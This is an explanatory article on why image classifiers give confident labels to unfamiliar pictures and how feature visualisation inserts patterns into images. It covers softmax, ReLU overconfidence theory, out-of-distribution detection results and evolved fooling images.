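# Pattern projection in image classifiers and the hallucinatory images of feature visualisation

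## How an image classifier turns any picture into a label

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, shows photographs of leaves that filled with birds and insects after an image classifier processed them. The original photographs had no birds, so the birds must have come from the network. Explaining how requires some background on what a classifier does with a picture.

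An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine", usually with a confidence score. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples rather than set by a programmer. In their basic form, these networks are closed-set classifiers, which must divide a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of labels that has no entry for "none of these".

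### From pixels to features

A picture is "numbers all the way down" to a computer, as The MIT Press Reader's *DeepDream* puts it. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (a common size for classifiers) has 150,528. The network passes these through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before. Networks in 2015 typically had 10 to 30 layers, according to Mordvintsev and colleagues.

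In a convolutional network, the most common kind at the time, a layer uses filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch that is black (0) in the left and middle columns and white (1) in the right column, the sum is 3. On a patch of even grey, it is 0, whatever the shade. So this filter responds to vertical edges with dark on the left and light on the right.

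The network then slides the same filter over the whole picture and gets a number at every position. Each number is an activation, the part of the network that computes it is a unit, and all the units that share a filter form a channel. The pattern that raises the activations is the channel's feature. A unit's layer, channel, and horizontal and vertical position together identify it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use these coordinates to select a single unit, a whole channel, or a whole layer, which includes every position in all its channels.

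Filters in the second layer run over the first layer's activations instead of over pixels, so they respond to arrangements of edges, and each unit draws on a larger patch of the picture. After a dozen such layers, the features can be quite elaborate. In Mordvintsev and colleagues' description, the first layer "maybe" responds to edges or corners, middle layers to shapes like a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The "maybe" is appropriate because nobody assigns these roles to the layers, and training settles on whatever features reduce the network's mistakes.

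This arithmetic works on any picture. The edge filter gives a number for a photograph of a dog, television static or an X-ray. The standard network never checks whether the picture resembles its training data. If the picture is of a kind absent from that data (an out-of-distribution image), the network still represents it in terms of the features it has. This is called pattern projection.

### ImageNet and its dogs

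The features a network learns depend on its training pictures. A large share of the classifiers that researchers study were trained on a 1,000-class selection that the organisers of a yearly competition drew from the much larger ImageNet collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images in the version used from 2012 on, with between 732 and 1,300 for each class. Training consists of running a picture through the network, comparing the output with the correct label, and adjusting every weight slightly so that the correct label would have scored higher. These steps are repeated millions of times.

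Every picture in this set has exactly one label from the list, even if it shows objects from several classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 15% to 21% of the validation images, which researchers use to measure accuracy, show objects from more than one class. One picture labelled "mouse" also contains objects from at least eleven other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. The classification task also gave a network no examples for which the right answer was to give no label, although the competition's separate object-detection task did include "negative" images, known to lack some of the objects in question.

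About 12% of the classes are dogs. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. As *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) explains, telling a miniature schnauzer from a dalmatian is a very different problem from telling a lobster from a teakettle. Russakovsky and colleagues put the total at 120 breeds, but the class list has 118. In the numbered copy that the Hugging Face user albertvillanova edited in *Replace YAML keys from int to str*, the domestic dogs run without a break from Chihuahua at 151 to Mexican hairless at 268, and *L-WISE* (2024), a study of how people learn visual categories, uses the same range as its "dog" group. A dingo, a dhole and an African hunting dog come shortly afterwards, but adding them makes 121, so it isn't obvious where 120 came from.

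Other animals are well represented too. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) counts 398 animal classes among the 1,000, including 57 for wild birds and 27 for insects. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe their network as trained "mostly" on animals, which is a bit strong if they used the standard list. This mix probably shapes the features more than the percentages suggest. Detailed features for fur, ears and muzzles help a network tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, and they are useful for a hundred other classes as well. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* offers a similar guess about household objects, which is that a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have few visual features in common, while birds all have eyes and beaks.

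The pictures in a class also don't always match its name, and a network learns to associate the label with whatever tended to be in them. Kisel and colleagues estimated that nearly a quarter of the training pictures labelled "tiger cat" show actual tigers. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts accepted only two of the 50 validation images for "black-footed ferret", and almost all the others showed pet ferrets photographed indoors.

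### Logits and softmax

At the end of the stack, the network turns its last set of activations into one raw score per label. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and Olah and colleagues suggest reading it as the evidence for its class. To get probabilities, the network puts the logits through a formula called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

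where $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$ and the sum runs over every label on the list. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit makes all the scores positive, and dividing by their total makes them add up to one. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the network's confidence.

Suppose that a classifier has only three labels and that two different pictures give it these logits:

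| Label | Logit, picture A | $e^z$ | Probability | Logit, picture B | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 | −6 | 0.00248 | 0.84 |
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | −8 | 0.00034 | 0.11 |
| banana | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | −9 | 0.00012 | 0.04 |
| total | | 64.71 | 1 | | 0.00294 | 1 |

(The rounded probabilities add up to 0.99.) Picture B scores ten points lower on every label. If logits are evidence, there is hardly any evidence in B for a dog or for anything else, and yet the output is the same 84% dog. The reason is easy to see in the formula. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top of the fraction by $e^c$ and every term on the bottom by $e^c$ as well, and the two cancel:

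$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level. That level isn't guaranteed to measure how much evidence the network found in the picture, because the usual training procedure scores a network only on its probabilities and so never rewards it for keeping the level low on strange pictures.

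Softmax guarantees that some label comes out on top, even for static, but it doesn't guarantee high confidence. With 1,000 labels and equal logits, each label gets a probability of 0.001, which is about as close as a closed-set classifier can come to giving no answer. For 99% confidence, the winning logit has to be about 11.5 higher than the others, if those are all equal, and a gap that large has to come from the features. The lack of a "none of these" label is therefore only part of the reason a network can be confident about noise.

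### CLIP and labels supplied later

A classifier's fixed list of labels is a design choice. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presented CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for text. In training, OpenAI gave them 32,768 images and their texts at a time, and adjusted both networks so that each image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts.

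To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes down the possible labels, typically each in a sentence like "A photo of a dog." CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each label's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It multiplies the similarities by a scale factor and applies softmax. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) calls this property "open-vocabulary".

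The wording of the labels can greatly affect accuracy. ImageNet has a class called "sorrel", which is a colour of horse but also a plant. Kisel and colleagues found that an open-source version of CLIP had 0% accuracy on this class with the label "sorrel" and 98% with "common sorrel horse".

An open vocabulary still leaves CLIP with a forced choice, because it divides all its probability among the labels someone has supplied. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the formula for models of this type, which is the softmax above with scaled similarities in place of the logits. The scale factor can turn small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and at that value similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22 become logits of 25, 23 and 22, which again give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Similarities of 0.05, 0.03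 and 0.02 would give the same probabilities. A user can add "a photo of static" to the list, but only a user who expects static would know to do so.

### Changing the picture instead of the weights

A classifier outputs a list of numbers and leaves the picture unchanged, so nothing described so far would make a bird appear in a photograph.

The missing piece is the gradient. Training needs to know, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. Calculus supplies the answer: the error is a smooth enough function of the weights, so one can take its derivative with respect to each of them, working backwards from the output layer by layer. But the activations are functions of the pixels as well. As Olah and colleagues point out, neural networks are generally differentiable with respect to their inputs, so the same calculation can hold the weights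 still and give, for every pixel, the change that would raise a chosen activation. One then moves the whole picture $x$ a small step in that direction,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats. This is activation maximisation.

The edge filter from earlier shows how this changes a picture. The filter's activation is the sum of each pixel times its weight, so the derivative for each pixel is its weight: −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. In a patch of even grey, every pixel is 0.5 and the activation is 0. A step of size 0.1 darkens the left column to 0.4 and brightens the right column to 0.6, which raises the activation to 0.6. After five steps, the left column is black, the right column is white and the activation is 3. The patch now contains an edge that came entirely from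 the filter.

For a unit ten layers up, the gradient is no longer a fixed stencil. It depends on what is already in the picture, which is why one has to recompute it at every step, and why a curve that slightly raises a beak feature can turn into a beak. The principle is the same, though: the steps write the feature into the image. (Without further constraints the result is often high-frequency noise that people can't recognise, so the well-known pictures all needed some extra help.)

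Amplifying a feature is easy to confuse with forcing the classifier to choose a label, because both can produce a dog where the original picture had none. The forced choice happens in the softmax, at the very end of the network, and results in a wrong label for an unchanged picture. Amplifying a feature changes the picture itself, and can do so from a unit, channel or layer deep inside the network without involving the labels.

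Softmax can make it harder to change a picture so that it looks more like a chosen class. Suppose someone wants picture A, with its logits of 4, 2 and 1, to look more like a dog. Lowering the "cat" logit to 0 and the "banana" logit to −1 raises the probability of "dog" from 0.84 to 0.98, but the dog logit stays at 4, so the picture needn't have become any more dog-like. Olah and colleagues report better-looking images when they raise the logit instead, though they say this may just be because softmax makes the optimisation harder.

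A "none of these" label would separate the two effects fairly cleanly. A classifier trained on good examples of that label could stop labelling static as a dog. The birds in the leaves would probably still appear, perhaps slightly altered by the retraining, because the network would still need the features that produce them to tell 57 kinds of wild bird apart.

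## Small classifiers shown noise and unrelated photographs

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested how classifiers respond to unrelated pictures by training four small networks, each on a different dataset, and showing them images from other datasets. One network learned handwritten digits (MNIST) and another learned digits from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The other two learned tiny colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other things, sorted into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100).

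On test photographs from its ten classes, the CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 and mislabelled 8.87% of the images. Its mean confidence was 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of these classes, and 0.825 on noise. Ten equal logits would give a confidence of 0.1, so the network's features separate the labels quite sharply even when no label fits the picture.

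Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and the other half by drawing every pixel at random. They then blurred all the images and stretched the contrast back to the full range, which produced soft blotches. Mean confidence was higher on these blotches than on any set of real but unrelated pictures, including photographs from CIFAR-100's classes (0.764) and photographs of classrooms (0.738), so confidence here doesn't measure how much a picture resembles the training data to a person.

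The digit network fits that intuition better. Its mean confidence was 0.991 on its own digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothes, 0.492 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.463 on noise. This is about the order one would expect if its features are pieces of pen strokes, which are common in letters but absent from noise. That explanation is a guess, because the experiment measured only outputs. Pattern projection seems weaker in this network, although 0.463 is still well above 0.1.

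Ordinary noise is also an easy test. Hein and colleagues then searched near each noise image for a version that produced higher confidence, using 200 gradient steps to adjust the pixels and changing none by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean confidence on the resulting images was 1.000 for all four networks, including the digit network. The altered images still look like noise, with no visible digits or animals. So a network can have low confidence on typical noise but nearly full confidence on noise images close to it.

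### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that multiplying every pixel of almost any picture by a larger and larger number makes a network's confidence tend to 1. The theorem covers a large family of networks that apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) between layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone.

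The proof begins with the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For a given picture, each unit is either on (its sum is positive and passes through) or off (its output is 0). As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, and all its layers collapse into a single formula for each label:

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $v_k$ is a list of weights of the same length, $a_k$ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results. A different on-off pattern gives a different $v_k$ and $a_k$. With $N$ units there are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the space of inputs splits into a finite number of regions, each with one formula per label. Each region has flat boundaries and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Convolutions,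 pooling and connections that skip layers preserve this structure.

Multiplying a picture $x$ by a growing scale $\alpha$ gives inputs $\alpha x$ along a ray that starts at the all-black picture. The ray can't leave a convex region and re-enter it, because the straight line between any two points in a convex region lies entirely inside that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually remains in one of them.

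In that last region the formula no longer changes, and the logit for label $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. Call the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ label 1. Its lead over another label $l$ is

$$z_1(\alpha x) - z_l(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_1 - v_l) \cdot x + (a_1 - a_l)$$

The number multiplying $\alpha$ is positive and the last bracket is fixed, so the lead grows without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_1}$ gives the confidence in terms of these leads:

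$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_l)}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks to 0 and $p_1$ tends to 1.

The "almost" in the theorem covers ties between labels. Two labels could have exactly the same weights in the last region, but Hein and colleagues assume this doesn't happen and consider it "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network. Two labels could also have the same $v_k \cdot x$ for a particular $x$, but this is true for only a vanishingly small share of all pictures.

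Suppose that the top label's lead over each other label is 0.2 times the scale:

| Scale | Lead | Confidence with 2 labels | Confidence with 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |

A tiny preference at scale 1 becomes near-certainty at scale 50, although multiplying every pixel value by 50 adds no evidence for the label.

Not all classifiers behave like this. A radial basis function network stores its training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on them:

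$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The double bars stand for distance, $\gamma$ sets how quickly a bump fades and $\alpha_{kl}$ is the weight of example $l$ for label $k$. Far from all the examples every bump is close to 0, so every logit is close to 0 and softmax spreads its probability evenly. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. All $K$ probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

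$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \left( \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)} \right)$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference in weights between two labels. With ten labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, for example, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance above about 2.2. The catch is that distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph shows (moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change almost every pixel). Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

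### Pixels have a maximum

The theorem assumes that an input can be scaled up without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1 and the brightest pixel in a picture is 0.5, the picture can be scaled up by a factor of two at most. The last region on the ray might begin far beyond the point where the inputs stop being images. So the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues say, and it can't by itself explain the 0.825 on noise.

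To test the construction, they took images of uniform random noise, without blurring, and looked for the smallest scaling factor at which each network was 99.9% confident. The median over 10,000 trials was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, 28.1 for house numbers and 1.5 for handwritten digits. They then clipped the scaled noise to the range from 0 to 1 to make proper images again. Each network still gave at least 98.7% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%.

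At a scale of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine in ten colour values to full brightness, which leaves a mostly white image with coloured specks. The CIFAR-10 network was over 95% confident about 99.9% of its clipped images. The digit network's result is more surprising, because it had the lowest confidence of the four on blurred noise but needed the smallest scale here. Confidence on noise evidently depends a lot on how the noise is made, so the digit network's 0.463 on blurred noise shouldn't be taken to mean that it resists noise in general.

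Layer normalisation also puts many current networks, such as vision transformers, outside the theorem. It shifts and rescales a layer's activations for each picture so that they always have the same mean and spread. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits after such a layer stay bounded however large the input. A single such layer is enough for stable behaviour far from the data, according to *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025). Even when the logits are bounded, though, the highest can exceed the others by enough to make the network nearly certain.

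### Thresholds, noise training and an extra class

The easiest remedy is to adjust the output. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before softmax, which brings the probabilities closer together. With $T = 10$, the lead in the table above grows by 0.02 per unit of scale instead of 0.2, and the confidence reaches 0.99995 at scale 500 instead of 50. The theorem still holds for any fixed temperature. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change which of two pictures gets the higher confidence.

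A rejection threshold makes the classifier give no label when its confidence is too low. It can't catch inputs that the classifier labels with confidence close to 1, but real images might be easier to catch. The usual test sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images pass, and measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, called the false positive rate. For the CIFAR-10 network in Hein and colleagues' experiment, 81.8% of the noise images, 78.3% of the house numbers and all of the optimised noise passed. For the digit network, none of the ordinary noise passed, but 37.4% of the letters did. A threshold can work, but how well it works depends on the network and the images.

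Changing the training goes deeper. Hein and colleagues made half of the images in every training batch noise and penalised the network for any confidence on them, a method they call CEDA. Their stronger version, ACET, first looks for the most confident image near each noise image and penalises the network for that one. The quantity that ACET training minimises is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, x_i) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_z \left[ \max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \leq 0.3} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u) \right]$$

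The first part is the ordinary loss on labelled pictures. In the second part, $z$ is a noise image, $u$ is any image whose pixels all lie within 0.3 of those of $z$, and $\lambda$ (here 1) sets the weight of the penalty. CEDA leaves out the search over $u$. The mean confidence of the three CIFAR-10 networks was:

| Pictures shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
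| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

CEDA lowered confidence on noise to the minimum possible but barely changed it on optimised noise, while ACET corrected the overconfidence on both. Neither method reduced accuracy (the ACET network mislabelled 8.44% of test photographs, slightly fewer than the ordinary one). Confidence on house numbers also fell greatly, even though the networks never trained on any, but confidence on the three sets of unrelated photographs barely changed. The noise training taught the networks to give every class equal probability when shown blotches, but it did nothing to discourage them from using their animal and vehicle features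 on a photograph of a classroom.

The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. The median scale at which the network reached 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for digits, but it was still finite. After clipping, the share of images with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but was still 50.2% for house numbers.

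Adding a "none of these" label, trained on a large collection of miscellaneous pictures, is not a guaranteed solution, because in a ReLU network it is just one more label with its own $v_k$ and $a_k$. Far along a ray, the network outputs the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, which need not be "none of these".

Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for the extra label so that it does win. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, while their extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those activations, with only positive weights. If one activation grows in proportion to the scale $\alpha$, an ordinary logit might be $5\alpha$ and the extra one $0.1\alpha^2$. The ordinary logit is larger at scale 10 (50 to 10), the two are equal at scale 50, and the extra logit is larger at scale 100 (1,000 to 500). They proved that, for ReLU networks, the extra label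 has the largest logit far along almost any ray.

They tested this on random noise multiplied by 10,000. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the threshold test accepted all of the noise. With a plain "none of these" label, the classifier accepted an average of 20% over five runs, with a standard error of 20, as would happen if four runs rejected all the noise and one accepted all of it. With the squared logit, it accepted none in any run. Squaring mattered much less for real images. Averaged over six sets of unrelated images and noise, the false positive rate was 51.1% with ordinary training, 5.7% with the plain extra label and 6.0% with the squared one. Most of that improvement must have come from the 300,000 miscellaneous pictures that both extra-label methods trained on.

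### Larger classifiers and harder pictures

Hein's networks were small even for 2018, and larger ones trained on ImageNet do better on noise. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, made 17 sets of synthetic images that any detector of unfamiliar images ought to catch, such as plain black, plain white and various kinds of noise. They give detailed results on seven of the sets for three networks. A simple threshold on confidence let through no black, white or grey images at all, and at most 2.2% of the images in any other set except one. (On that one, a network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes let through 60.5%.)

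More sophisticated detectors did worse on these images. A popular kind ignores the labels' probabilities and looks at the feature vector $\phi(x)$, the list of activations just before the logits. It computes the average vector $\mu_c$ for each class and the typical spread $\Sigma$ of the vectors around their averages, and then measures how far a new picture is from each class:

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

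This is the Mahalanobis distance, and the detector rejects pictures that are far from every class. It often beats a confidence threshold on real photographs, but with two of the three networks it accepted every black, white and grey image. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains that images with little variation produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors, which in many networks get small distances whatever the picture shows. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 reduced the detector's failures on three networks from 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests to none. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of photographs, the false positive rate averaged 52.7% for the confidence threshold and 34.9% for the rescaled distance.

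Rates like these can be misleading, because many of the supposedly unfamiliar photographs contain things the network was trained to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from each of the common test sets and found that 59.5% of those from one set of places, and 57.0% of those from one set of species, showed something from an ImageNet class. One place category was "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. A network that confidently identifies hay in a hayfield is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

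In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 validation images that carry one of the 1,000 labels but show something outside the list, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". They then combined eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors for unfamiliar images. With the best detector for each set, their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, failed to flag 1.2% of the images in a set of unfamiliar plants and 16.9% of those in NINCO, a set that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked by hand. It failed to flag 65.0% of the 655 images. The best detectors were chosen after testing, so a real system would do somewhat worse. With a plain confidence threshold, the eight classifiers failed to flag between 70.5% and 85.8% of the 655.

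Current classifiers can therefore recognise a picture as unfamiliar if it is different enough, but mostly can't if it shows a close relative of something on the list. This makes sense because features that tell an electric ray from other sea creatures are likely to respond to a fish that isn't on the list, and training never rewarded the network for telling the two apart.

With a fixed list of labels, CLIP-type models generally do no better here than ImageNet classifiers, even though they have seen far more kinds of things. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, ran 50,000 ImageNet images through six such models twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once without the correct one, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. With a threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers from the first round, only 46.2% of all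 the accepted answers were correct. That works out to accepting about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers in the second round. The best of the six models reached 58.4%.

CLIP's list is easy to extend, however, and Rozumnyi and colleagues tested what happens when one adds labels purely to catch unfamiliar images. The detector measures what share of a picture's total similarity goes to the original 1,000 labels and rejects the picture if the share is too low. The results, averaged over eight CLIP-type models, were:

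| Extra labels | Unfamiliar plants let through | The 655 ImageNet images let through |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence threshold) | 41.8% | 79.7% |
| 5,000 words from the dictionary WordNet, chosen to be unlike ImageNet's labels | 1.2% | 74.6% |
| 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, listed by GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the 655 images' subjects | not tested | 13.8% |

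Each list helps mainly with the pictures it covers. The last row is the most informative, although nobody could use it in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance. The models' features are mostly good enough to distinguish these images from ImageNet's classes, but the right word is missing from the list. Adding more words isn't a solution, because Miller and colleagues found that ever longer lists also cause more mistakes on familiar objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues saw a milder limit with their extra labels. On the 655 images, going from 20 relatives per class to about 74 slightly raised the share let through.

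For specialised pictures, the features themselves can be the problem. On an almond image task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, CLIP with its standard settings gave the right label only 20.34% of the time, and detectors based on it generally did worse than specialised ones. Medical versions of CLIP fall somewhere in between. In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) note that two images can have the same highest similarity to any label but very different similarities to the other labels, a difference that a confidence score discards. Their detector keeps all the similarities, from several layers, along with the visual features. They tested it on tissue images that differ moderately from the familiar ones. Given a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it gave the unfamiliar one the higher anomaly score 87.54% of the time, far more often than confidence-based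 methods did. With a second medical model, though, a Mahalanobis distance on the visual features alone worked better.

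## Evolved images that AlexNet labels with near certainty

The noise in Hein and colleagues' experiment still looked like noise after it was optimised. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already found much stranger pictures, using a larger network and a different kind of search. Some look like television static, and others look like wallpaper with neat stripes, grids and curves. Nguyen and colleagues called them fooling images, meaning images that people can't recognise but that a network labels with high confidence.

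Nguyen and colleagues used AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their copy mislabelled 42.6% of ordinary test photographs.

### How the search works

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through random changes and selection. Their version keeps one picture for each class, the champion, which is the picture with the highest probability for that class so far. It then repeats four steps:

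1. Pick one of the champions at random.
2. Make random changes (mutations) to a copy of it.
3. Run the copy through AlexNet to get a probability for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the current champion, put the copy in the champion's place.

A descendant of the best "starfish" can therefore become the best "baseball". The search needs only the network's outputs, whereas activation maximisation needs gradients from inside the network. The search also scores pictures by their softmax probabilities, so a picture can score higher just by lowering the other classes' logits.

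The algorithm stored pictures in one of two ways. The first was a list of pixel values, three for each of 256 by 256 pixels, and it produced pictures that look like static. The values started out random, and each initially had a 10% chance of mutating, which halved every 1,000 generations.

The second is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's position $(x, y)$ and returns its colour. A single mutation changes the formula, so it can alter the whole picture. If $x = 0$ is the middle of the picture, a formula that uses $x$ only through $e^{-x^2}$ gives the same colour at $x$ and $-x$, which makes the left and right halves mirror images. A formula that uses $y$ only through $\sin(y)$ produces a pattern that repeats from top to bottom.

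CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. People had evolved CPPN pictures on the website Picbreeder by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name people had given it. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would produce recognisable pictures too.

### Confidence on digits and ImageNet

They ran the search on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits:

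| Network | Pictures | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixel noise | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixel noise | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had only 60,000 training images, compared with AlexNet's 1.3 million. The result for pixel noise seemed to fit this explanation, although AlexNet's confidence still passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

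The search had mostly stopped too early. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the AlexNet experiments and got similar median confidence scores, 25.89% for noise and 90.81% for patterns. When it raised the number of noise pictures tried per class from 8,000 to 50,000, the median for noise rose to 99.91%. So the larger training set doesn't seem to have made AlexNet immune to noise, although finding the right noise took longer.

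On real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3%, or 86.7% for those it labelled correctly. A typical evolved pattern scored about as high as a photograph that AlexNet labelled correctly. The comparison is a bit unfair, because each pattern was the best of a great many candidates. The experiment shows that meaningless images that AlexNet labels with high confidence exist for most classes, but such images may rarely turn up by chance.

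Classifiers seem to label patterns less consistently when the patterns were not evolved to produce a particular label. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. The classifiers assigned the rangoli images to many unrelated classes.

### What the patterns contain

Many of the patterns make some sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Among the digits, patterns for 1 tend to have vertical bars and patterns for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. (A selection of the ImageNet patterns also won an award at a student art exhibition.)

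Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the other 999, not everything else a typical member has. For a baseball, red stitching may be enough to rule out nearly every other label, so the picture doesn't need a round ball. A class often had more than one solution. Within a run, the champions for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three toy dog breeds, but another run produced different-looking champions for the same classes.

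Many patterns repeat one element. To test whether the repetition was only a by-product of using CPPNs, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images AlexNet's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should be less confident when an image contains many pairs of ears.

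This is decent evidence that AlexNet doesn't need correct global structure to give a high score, and it fits later findings that such networks rely heavily on texture. It's weaker evidence that AlexNet learned nothing about structure, because photographs with a dozen fox ears are rare, so training would hardly ever have penalised a rule that raises the fox score with each extra ear.

Whether people can see the same features depends on how one asks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the regular patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With all 48 labels to choose from, agreement was only about 10%, according to a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

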